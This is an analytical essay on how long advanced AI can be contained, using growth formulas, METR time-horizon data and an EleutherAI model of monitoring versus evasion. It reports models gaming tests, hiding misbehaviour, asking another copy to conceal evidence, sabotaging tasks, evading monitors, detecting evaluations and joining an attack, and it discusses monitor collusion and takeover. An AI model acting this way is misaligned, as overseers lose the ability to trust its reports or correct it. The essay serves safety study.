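
*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) defends such delays on the grounds that compulsory waits for approval affect the most capable agents disproportionately, because these agents waste so little time that they have no idle time to absorb a wait. They also cannot learn new facts about the physical world faster than someone can run the experiments. But the paper concedes that its controls cannot stop an agent that bypasses them and acts on the world immediately, before anyone responds. Aguirre's argument about a contest applies here too, because a required signature restrains only a system that cannot get round it.

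The comparison also leaves out other AI systems that could run at the company's speed, watch what the staff did and wake the executive for anything serious. The executive would then have to trust those systems, though a simpler system with one narrow job might be much easier to trust.

Aguirre's conclusion is about superintelligence, so it gives little reason to think that people cannot contain the first dangerous systems. It is better read as an argument that the period when people can contain AI will end. He also allows that people might in theory control even superintelligence through formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to have certain properties. People would have to develop these systems with extreme care and expand them gradually, which would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

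### What the impossibility theorem proves

A well-known theorem seems to rule out even that route. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) considers a machine that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world. The machine counts as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people.

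Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no program can do this correctly in every case. If someone had a perfect halting test, they could write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The test would be wrong about this program, so a perfect test cannot exist.

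Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect halting test:

1. Take any program T and input I, and suppose someone wants to know whether T stops.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm causes harm if T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine.
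4. Apply the harm test to HaltHarm. An answer of "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every program and input. Nobody can do that, so a perfect harm test cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program, and conclude that no general procedure can contain it. Rice's theorem, a broader result, rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs do. By the same reasoning, they say, people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

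The proof rules out a single test that works on every possible program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. A developer can manage with a much weaker test, such as one that blocks every program it fails to prove safe. That test would also block some harmless programs, which violates the theorem's definition of containment but might be acceptable in a laboratory. Operators can also cut off every run after an hour, and they can wait to see whether a program stops within that time.

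The proof also assumes that the machine's language includes an operation that harms people, and much of containment consists of removing such operations. If a program has no means of causing harm, nobody needs to predict what it will compute. Ensuring this is hard because even text on a screen can mislead its reader, but that is a problem of engineering and human psychology, which the theorem does not cover.

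The same theorem applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They think it far from obvious that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That view is reasonable, but it is a separate judgement that does not follow from the proof.

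Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipate the objection that engineers already verify some restricted programs, including software for train scheduling. They answer that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, so it could not be restricted enough to verify. They may be right. If so, the obstacle is what people want the machine to do, since the theorem leaves open whether they could contain the same machine while it did something narrower.

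### Containable for which work?

A very capable model could be used as a theorem prover on a computer with no network connection. It receives a mathematical statement and searches for a formal proof. A small, simple program checks every proof, and people see only whether the program accepted one. The model could be far better at mathematics than its operators, and could even be hostile, but it can do very little to influence anyone with one word of output. To contain it, the operators need a guarded room, isolated hardware and a checker they have examined thoroughly.

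This arrangement could still fail through a flaw in the checker or the hardware. The operators might also start reading the proofs out of curiosity, or ask the model which theorem to try next. Each such change makes the model more useful and gives it another way to affect the world.

Now suppose a company uses the same model as a research agent across all its teams. To do the job well, the model has to read the company's code, run experiments on thousands of chips, exchange messages with staff and probably use the internet. Much of its output would be judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as which experiment is worth running. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect the risk: how critical the systems are that the AI works with, what resources it can reach, and what actions it is allowed to take. The research agent scores high on all three, where the theorem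 prover scored low.

The company could still contain the research agent for a while, with monitoring, narrow permissions and human approval for important steps. This would cost much more than guarding the theorem prover, partly because it would slow the work down. As models improved, the company might eventually find that no defence it could afford would contain the research agent, although the same model would still be safe enough as an offline prover.

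Whether a system can be contained therefore depends on the system, the work people want from it and the effort they put into defence. A single capability level can mark the end of the containable period only if the work and the defence stay fixed. In practice both will change, and a company could end the period sooner without training a better model, by giving its current one more access. It would have a strong commercial reason to do this, because a research agent can help build the next model, which a machine that answers "proved" mostly cannot do.

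## What sets the length of the period

A company shortens the period in which its model can be contained by giving the model more access, and lengthens it by improving safeguards. A simple formula combines these effects with the growing capability of new models to estimate how long the period lasts.

### A formula for the length

Suppose capability runs along a single scale. The closing lies W units above the opening, capability grows by g units a year, and better defences raise the closing by h units a year. After t years, capability has risen gt units above the opening, and the closing is W + ht units above it. The period ends when the two meet, at gt = W + ht. Its length in years is therefore:

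t = W / (g − h)

If h is at least as large as g, capability never reaches the point at which the period would end. The usable period is t minus the recognition delay.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives some plausible numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates this score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. In 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by 14 or 15 points a year. Suppose W is 15 points and people take seven months to recognise the danger and act on it, as in the earlier example.

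| Capability growth (g), points a year | Improvement in defences (h), points a year | Containable period | Usable period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 15 | 5 | 18 months | 11 months |
| 30 | 5 | about 7 months | about a week |
| 30 | 10 | 9 months | 2 months |
| 30 | 20 | 18 months | 11 months |
| 15 | 15 or more | does not end | does not end |

Only the difference between g and h matters. If capability growth doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and defences also improve twice as fast, the period still halves, from 18 months to 9. To keep it at 18 months, defences would have to improve four times as fast, by 20 points a year instead of 5.

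Because of the recognition delay, the usable period shrinks by a larger proportion than the containable period. When g doubles and h stays at 5, the containable period shrinks by 60%, but the usable period shrinks from 11 months to about a week.

When the two rates are close together, small changes in either also have a large effect on the length of the period. With g at 15, raising h from 10 to 14 lengthens the period from three years to fifteen. Nobody can measure either rate that precisely, so a claim that defences are nearly keeping up is little help in estimating how much time is left.

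A second example is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes the best-known measurements. Horizons grow by doubling, so the length of the period is the number of doublings between its opening and closing, multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

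Suppose the period begins at 16 hours (two working days) and ends at 2,000 hours (about a working year), which is roughly seven doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the fastest of METR's estimates, the period lasts about 20 months. It lasts 28 months if each doubling takes four months, and 47 months if each takes 207 days, which is close to METR's older estimate of seven months.

### What a point or a doubling is worth

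All these thresholds are illustrative. Nobody has shown that a system becomes dangerous at 16 hours or uncontainable at 2,000, and neither scale measures how hard a system is to contain. A model could gain 15 ECI points mostly by getting better at mathematics, which would hardly help it escape a data centre, or it could become much better at hacking while gaining very few points.

Another problem with the formula is that it makes sense only if a unit represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but a benchmark measures something related to capability, so an extra point can represent a larger gain in capability at one part of the scale than at another.

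Time horizons have this fault over at least part of their range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the one METR had assumed, which gives the example above some mild support. But the example runs up to 2,000 hours, and METR said in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours.

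The speed of doubling is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts and some had none. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months at the fastest rate. A forecast of when capability will reach a given level could therefore be wrong by months even if it uses the correct growth rate.

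### How far safeguards can stretch the limit

W is harder to estimate than g, because nobody knows where either end of the period lies. The best-known argument that W is small comes from the 2026 dispute over how to divide effort between alignment and containment. It measures systems in invented "intelligence points", with 200 defined as the level of the weakest system that could take over if developers had made no effort to contain it. A first round of safeguards that take fairly little effort would raise that level to 225. For example, developers might use copies of a model to monitor one another, set traps that tempt a misaligned system to reveal itself, and look for warning signs in the model's internal activity.

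Containment work would then have added only 25 points. One researcher argued that further work would add less and less, because each extra safeguard has to contain a more capable opponent. Alignment work is also difficult, but it deals with training methods and data rather than an opponent looking for ways around it. The researcher therefore wanted about eight people working on alignment for each one on containment, up from an estimated four.

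The 25-point figure is an assumption, and how much it matters depends on how the period is defined. If capability grows by 10 points a month, the narrow period lasts two and a half months. If the broad period starts at 100 points, when systems can first do serious damage, it lasts ten months without the safeguards and twelve and a half with them. Making the broad period a quarter longer is a decent return on cheap safeguards, even if the narrow period still looks far too short.

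Critics also thought 25 was too low. One replied that preventing unauthorised copies inside a developer's own network might make a takeover much harder. The critic thought developers had a good chance of preventing them, because they can stop a system from thinking unobserved and can block or examine suspicious actions. When asked why this should be easier than stopping other attacks, the critic conceded that it was not especially easy and that the argument depended on such measures being strong in general.

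Another reply was that limits on what a system can access should remain effective for longer than attempts to spot bad behaviour, because developers who restrict a system's permissions don't have to predict each of its actions. Some of this was conceded in the original argument, which cast more doubt on monitors. A monitor as capable as the system it watches might collude with it, and a weaker monitor that developers trust more would gradually fall behind.

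A third critic expected containment to outlast alignment by a wide margin. Training for good behaviour can produce a model that only looks well behaved, because looking good earns the reward. Developers can avoid training a model against the tools they use to inspect its internal activity, so those tools only have to withstand the model's own efforts to fool them. The critic thought this was easier than withstanding the training process.

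These replies make a wider W plausible but don't estimate its size. They also suggest that its size depends on the kind of safeguard. A safeguard that relies on outwitting the system will add little time against much more capable systems. Removing the system's means of doing harm could add much more time, though it also makes the system less useful.

How fast defences improve is equally uncertain. A rough guess from another online discussion was that making servers 10% more secure might force a system to be 1% more intelligent to escape. At that rate, raising the limit from 200 to 225 would take about twelve successive improvements of 10%, which together would make the servers about three times as secure. The guess is not based on data, but it illustrates how a great deal of security work could change h only slightly.

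Defences can also get worse. If a company gives its agents more access every month, or if dangerous systems need less computing power over time, the closing moves down and h is negative. With g at 15 and h at minus 5, the 12-month period shrinks to nine months.

### The gap between capability and control

The formula is a special case of a more general idea that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the capability-control gap. They write it as:

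G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for a critical gap, G_crit, at which control stops being adequate.

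Suppose the gap is G₀ when systems first become dangerous, and the gap and G_crit grow at constant rates g and h. Control then becomes inadequate after (G_crit − G₀) / (g − h) years. This is the same formula, with W as the margin of control that people have when the period begins. A widening gap is not in itself an emergency, because safeguards can keep an adequate margin for some time while it widens, but a gap that has stopped growing may already be too large.

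Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to put numbers into their version because capability and control have no common unit, and rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. They prefer to keep separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, because in a single score, improvements in one area could hide a serious weakness in another.

Suppose a company could prevent a system from hacking its way out for 24 months, from sabotaging research for 18 and from manipulating staff for seven. The average is about 16 months, but the period ends after seven, when the first defence fails. An estimate of W that averages over many skills will therefore tend to be too long, unless the weakest defence is about as strong as the rest.

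### How fast capability is growing

Estimates of g depend heavily on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, so the estimated growth between them became faster. The 89-day figure comes from the same update but covers only the period since 2024. METR also measures some models well after their release and skips others (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), so a change of pace can take a while to appear in its estimates.

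*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but presumably not once it became a large part. Going from 16 to 2,000 hours would take about two years at tenfold growth a year and more than four at threefold.

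The predicted slowdown had not clearly arrived by late November. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This does not quite refute the prediction, because growth can be exponential and still slower than before.

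The same update found models much weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably helps explain the difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer.

That could shorten the period. Many steps in a cyber attack are easy to check, since a break-in either works or fails, so the skills that shorten the period may be among the fastest to improve. Defence includes designing good tests, and AI was no use to METR's staff for that. For now, AI may be raising g more than h.

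### Research that speeds itself up

The examples so far assume that g is constant. This is doubtful, because the systems that start the period could help build the ones that end it. If a model speeds up AI research, its successor arrives sooner and does more of the research, so the model after that also arrives sooner.

The 18-month period assumes that g stays at 15 and h at 5. After six months, the gap between capability and the closing has narrowed by 5 points, to 10. If g then doubles to 30, those 10 points take less than five months, and the whole period lasts about 11 months. Anyone planning at the six-month mark would have expected another year.

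Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI companies would probably automate their own research before most other skilled work, because they understand it best, pay very high salaries for it and expect enormous gains from speeding it up. They would also move computing power towards it. He roughly guessed that OpenAI used a quarter of its computing power for customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. Once AI could do the research, a company might use a fifth to run its AI researchers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, leaving almost nothing for customers.

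At the time of the interview, models could do software tasks that took a person about an hour and a half. Greenblatt expected that length to double every two to four months over the following year, which fits METR's later figure of 89 days. He thought there was about a 25% chance that AI that could largely automate an AI company would exist within four years, and a 50% chance within eight.

He also expected people to lose track of the work. With AI systems quickly writing most of the code, a misaligned system might run much of a company's computing unmonitored. Staff could be wrong even about which code had run. Automated research could therefore raise g while weakening the defences.

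The period would be very short under the most extreme forecasts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions some economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If five years of progress took six months, g would be 150 points a year. With h still at 5, a 15-point period would then last just over five weeks.

A feedback loop does not have to run away like this. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that ideas still have to pass tests, experiments may have to wait for scarce computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. AI could also help with evaluation and defence, which would raise h. They consider it established that AI can usefully assist research, but consider a self-sustaining loop unproven.

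### Has the acceleration begun?

Anthropic has published one of the most direct measures of how far it has automated its research. It rated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, and reported in September 2026 that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better AI.)

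But the share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure how fast Anthropic's models improve. If Claude led the easier quarter of the projects and progress depended on the harder ones, the models might improve no faster than before. Anthropic's own statements about speed were much more cautious. In its public risk report in August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, but one smaller than the doubling it uses as its threshold for automated research.

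The private version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR read both versions and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

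METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen people there. They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. In the 18-month example, multiplying g by 1.3 would leave about 12 months, and multiplying it by 3 would leave four and a half.

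The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. For the industry as a whole, 1.4 is the more relevant figure, and it would shorten the 18 months to about 11.

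Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further doubts from METR. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR thought its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks sped up progress further.

The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because only the part caused by AI feeds into further acceleration. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and did not yet make fully autonomous contributions.

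Anthropic employees reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They conflict less with a doubling than they appear to. If people did half of each research cycle 12 times as fast, but spent the other half waiting for experiments that took as long as before, the whole cycle would be about 1.85 times as fast.

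Outsiders cannot check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

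Some informed people had expected less. Greenblatt, who is not a sceptic about automated research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had not agreed by early November, when McCandlish promised a separate analysis from the company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI had fully automated it.

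Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the best reason to doubt that g has risen as much as benchmarks suggest. It draws on data about how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than any test. The length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Test tasks tend to be tidy because a computer has to mark them, so extrapolating from test results will overestimate what AI can do in an office. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, and four months is a short time for estimating a trend.

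METR and Naam could both be right. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, and METR also found models much weaker at work that calls for judgement. The evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly good, but the case for a doubling across the whole industry is weak. The right value of g also depends on what would end the period. If systems became uncontainable mainly through skill at hacking, the fast benchmark rate might be about right. If they also had to manage money, suppliers and human opponents for months, Naam's slower rate would be a better guide.

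### When capability jumps

The formula also assumes that capability rises continuously, but it rises in steps because developers train and release separate models. If g is 15 points a year and developers release a new model every four months, each model is about 5 points better than the last. A period spanning 15 points then gives them about three generations to test and correct their safeguards on. If they instead release one much larger model a year, average growth is the same, but they may have only one generation to learn from.

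A step larger than W could skip the period. Suppose the best model is 3 points below the opening and its successor is 20 points better, which puts the successor 17 points above the opening and 2 points beyond the closing. On a chart covering several years, growth might still look like a steady 15 points a year, and the formula would still give 12 months, even though the real period would be zero.

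Forecasts have already missed some large jumps in narrower skills. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers also measure how long a task they can do without writing anything down. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 predicted that this length would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can probably manage 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra was close to the top of what the test can measure. A jump like this could also lower the capability level at which containment stops working, since one way to monitor a model is to read its written reasoning.

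People outside a company can see a sudden jump where its researchers saw steady progress. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR's estimate of the acceleration rose to 1.9 partly because it included unreleased models, which Anthropic had left out of the 1.7 it published with Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic released only the last of the three, the public would see the progress of all three at once. A government that based its safeguards on public models could then find that the new model had used up most of W before anyone outside the company had tested it.

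## Why danger may be recognised late

Governments that see only public models may recognise a dangerous model late, and its developer may also be slow to notice. Testers may need months to build harder tests, outsiders may wait months more for access, and the model may behave better in tests than in actual use. Together, these ordinary delays can postpone recognition by seven months, as in the earlier examples.

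### When tests stop giving an answer

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used methods the tasks ruled out, and METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
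|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 18 months of progress at recent rates. If systems became dangerous at 16 hours, as in the earlier illustration, METR's usual method would put Sol below that threshold and the other two methods would put it far above.

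A model that finds a bug in a test has not shown that it could do 270 hours of work, so scoring the attempt as a success would overstate its demonstrated ability. But scoring it as a plain failure hides information about how dangerous the model might be, because finding such bugs could also help it break out of a restricted environment. Leaving these attempts out meant that METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

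METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This was reasonable, but assuming that a new model is close to the trend is a poor way to detect one well above it.

Longer tasks would help, but they take time to build, partly because skilled people have to attempt them first. As of 6 October, the last update logged on METR's public tracker was from 8 May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR published results on much longer tasks on 20 November, eleven weeks after Astra's release.

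Researchers had similar trouble measuring how much Astra could do without writing down its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, so they had to add ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon at eight minutes to an hour. A near-perfect score can still serve as an alarm because it confirms that a model has reached a certain level, but it can't show how far above that level the model is.

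### Better software and more copies

On 3 September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, and a harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the lower score came from the standard harness of the foundation, which runs the test. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage which information stays available to the model.

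The standard harness is better for comparing models, but a model's danger depends on the best system anyone can build around it. A developer could test a model with ordinary software, find it safe and release it, and someone else could write much better software six months later. The weights would be the same, so nothing would prompt the developer to test the model again. Similarly, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% nearly six months after its release, when METR changed both its tasks and its testing software, so the software may account for only part of the increase.

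Most tests also measure one agent at a time. Suppose an agent succeeds at a break-in only 1% of the time, which a tester might reasonably treat as a failure. If 500 copies tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99.3%. Real copies would often fail for the same reason, so the true figure could be much lower. But copies can also divide up the work and share what they learn, which a test of a single agent would miss. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

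### Models that outsiders never see

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased model, Model 2, which staff already used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains such exploratory versions.

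Outside testers who examine only models about to be released will never test one like Model 2. Yet a model that writes a company's code and generates its training data is well placed to influence the next model, including by sabotage. Internal use can therefore be riskier than public use in some ways, even though far fewer people have access.

People inside an AI company can also be slow to recognise danger. OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

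Outsiders who do get access depend on the company's permission. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

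### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently during the test. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. One such run is weak evidence about released models, but it suggests that awareness can increase a great deal during training.

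How much this matters depends on how many tests the model recognises, and which ones. Suppose it misbehaves on 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, chosen at random, testers will measure a rate of about 4%, close to the true rate. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.25%. Even at 20.6%, the error could be large if the model mainly recognises tests for the most dangerous behaviour, because those tests are hard to make realistic.

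Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In Google DeepMind's audits, its Gemini models sabotaged about 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but less than 1% when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that these audits deliberately gave the models incentives to misbehave.

One way to check a model's behaviour is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. This is less useful if the model can do more work without writing anything, as Astra can, or if its written reasoning is misleading. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra performed better than earlier models but was better at avoiding monitoring. In experiments with agents that hide side tasks, monitors have caught about 30% to 90% of them, depending partly on whether the monitor could see the agent's reasoning.

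Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI found and reported incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

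If fewer problems are found in OpenAI's next model, the company might have fixed them, or the model might be better at hiding them. METR thinks outsiders could not tell which from an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### A race between monitoring and evasion

AI can help people find misbehaviour by AI systems, and it can also help those systems hide it. In 2026, an EleutherAI project led by David Johnston built a mathematical model of this race. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same kind.

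Let m be the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and known problems, and e the stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice. The share of misbehaviour that people observe is:

O = m / (m + e)

Cooperative AI systems and people add to m. Uncooperative systems add to e, but e grows even when nobody is hiding anything, because larger and more automated AI projects are harder to watch.

Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and f the share of misbehaviour that developers have both observed and fixed. The amount of new uncooperative work is then:

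(1 − f) × (L + k × u)

L is "leakage", the uncooperative work that people and cooperative systems produce by accident. The factor k measures how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. Each generation, u moves towards the uncooperative share of new work. If u rises, more work goes into evasion and less into monitoring, so f falls and u can rise further.

The model measures time in doublings of AI labour. Fast and slow progress therefore lead to the same outcome, but fast progress gets there sooner. EleutherAI estimated the starting values from public evidence where it could find any:

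| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Company monitoring and audits |
| Share of misbehaviour observed (O) | 50% | Experiments with monitors, and a comparison with cybersecurity |
| True uncooperative share (u) | 5% | The two figures above |
| Leakage rate | 6.2% | Calculated to match present conditions |
| Self-reproduction (k) | 1 | Assumed equal for both pools |
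| Evasion compared with monitoring, per unit of work | 2 | Judgement, without strong evidence |
| Time to halve a known kind of misbehaviour | 4 months | Five Anthropic model cards |
| Time for AI labour to double | 5 months | Revenue, computing power and efficiency |

With these values, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%. Of every 100 units of AI labour at that point, 75 are cooperative but still produce about 4.7 units of uncooperative work. The other 25 produce 25 more, for a total of 29.7. By then people observe only about a third of misbehaviour and fix about 19% of the 29.7 units, which leaves roughly 24. Developers discard some of the work they catch, so total output is about 96 units, and the 24 uncooperative units are 25% of that.

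This balance is fragile. If the uncooperative share reached 50%, the equations would put it at about 49% in new work, so it would barely fall. Raising k by only 3% to 4% is enough to tip the model into full takeover. After that, people keep falling further behind, because most of the AI labour they would need to catch up is working against them. The tipping point is a threshold in the rates, and the model has no single moment when control passes from people to AI. EleutherAI warns that its equations are less reliable once the uncooperative pool is large.

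Other plausible values give much better or worse results. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it chose somewhat arbitrarily. With the central values, tripling the effort on monitoring would keep the share below 10%, and so would fixing known problems about six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixing could only lower the share to about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not observed.

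The most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour spreads itself. Hardly any does today, and EleutherAI simply expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread itself, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. On the other hand, the model holds the leakage rate constant, and alignment might get harder as systems become more capable. It also leaves out any change in policy as misbehaviour rises. The 25% figure therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. The feedback it illustrates is more plausible, since a developer that relies on AI to check AI has a problem if the checkers are compromised.

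### Could misbehaviour give an early warning?

EleutherAI hopes that a better version of the model could give warning before control is lost. The simplest warning sign in the simulations is whether observed misbehaviour is above its present level when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. EleutherAI calls this point "parity" and puts it about a year from the model's starting conditions.

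| Time of reading | Good outcomes if misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Good outcomes if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 60% | 29% |
| AI contributes five times as much as people | 79% | 22% |

The later reading is more informative, but at EleutherAI's rate of growth it comes about a year after parity. Among the simulated futures in which the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the fastest quarter pass 20% within five months of parity, so the later reading would come too late in those cases.

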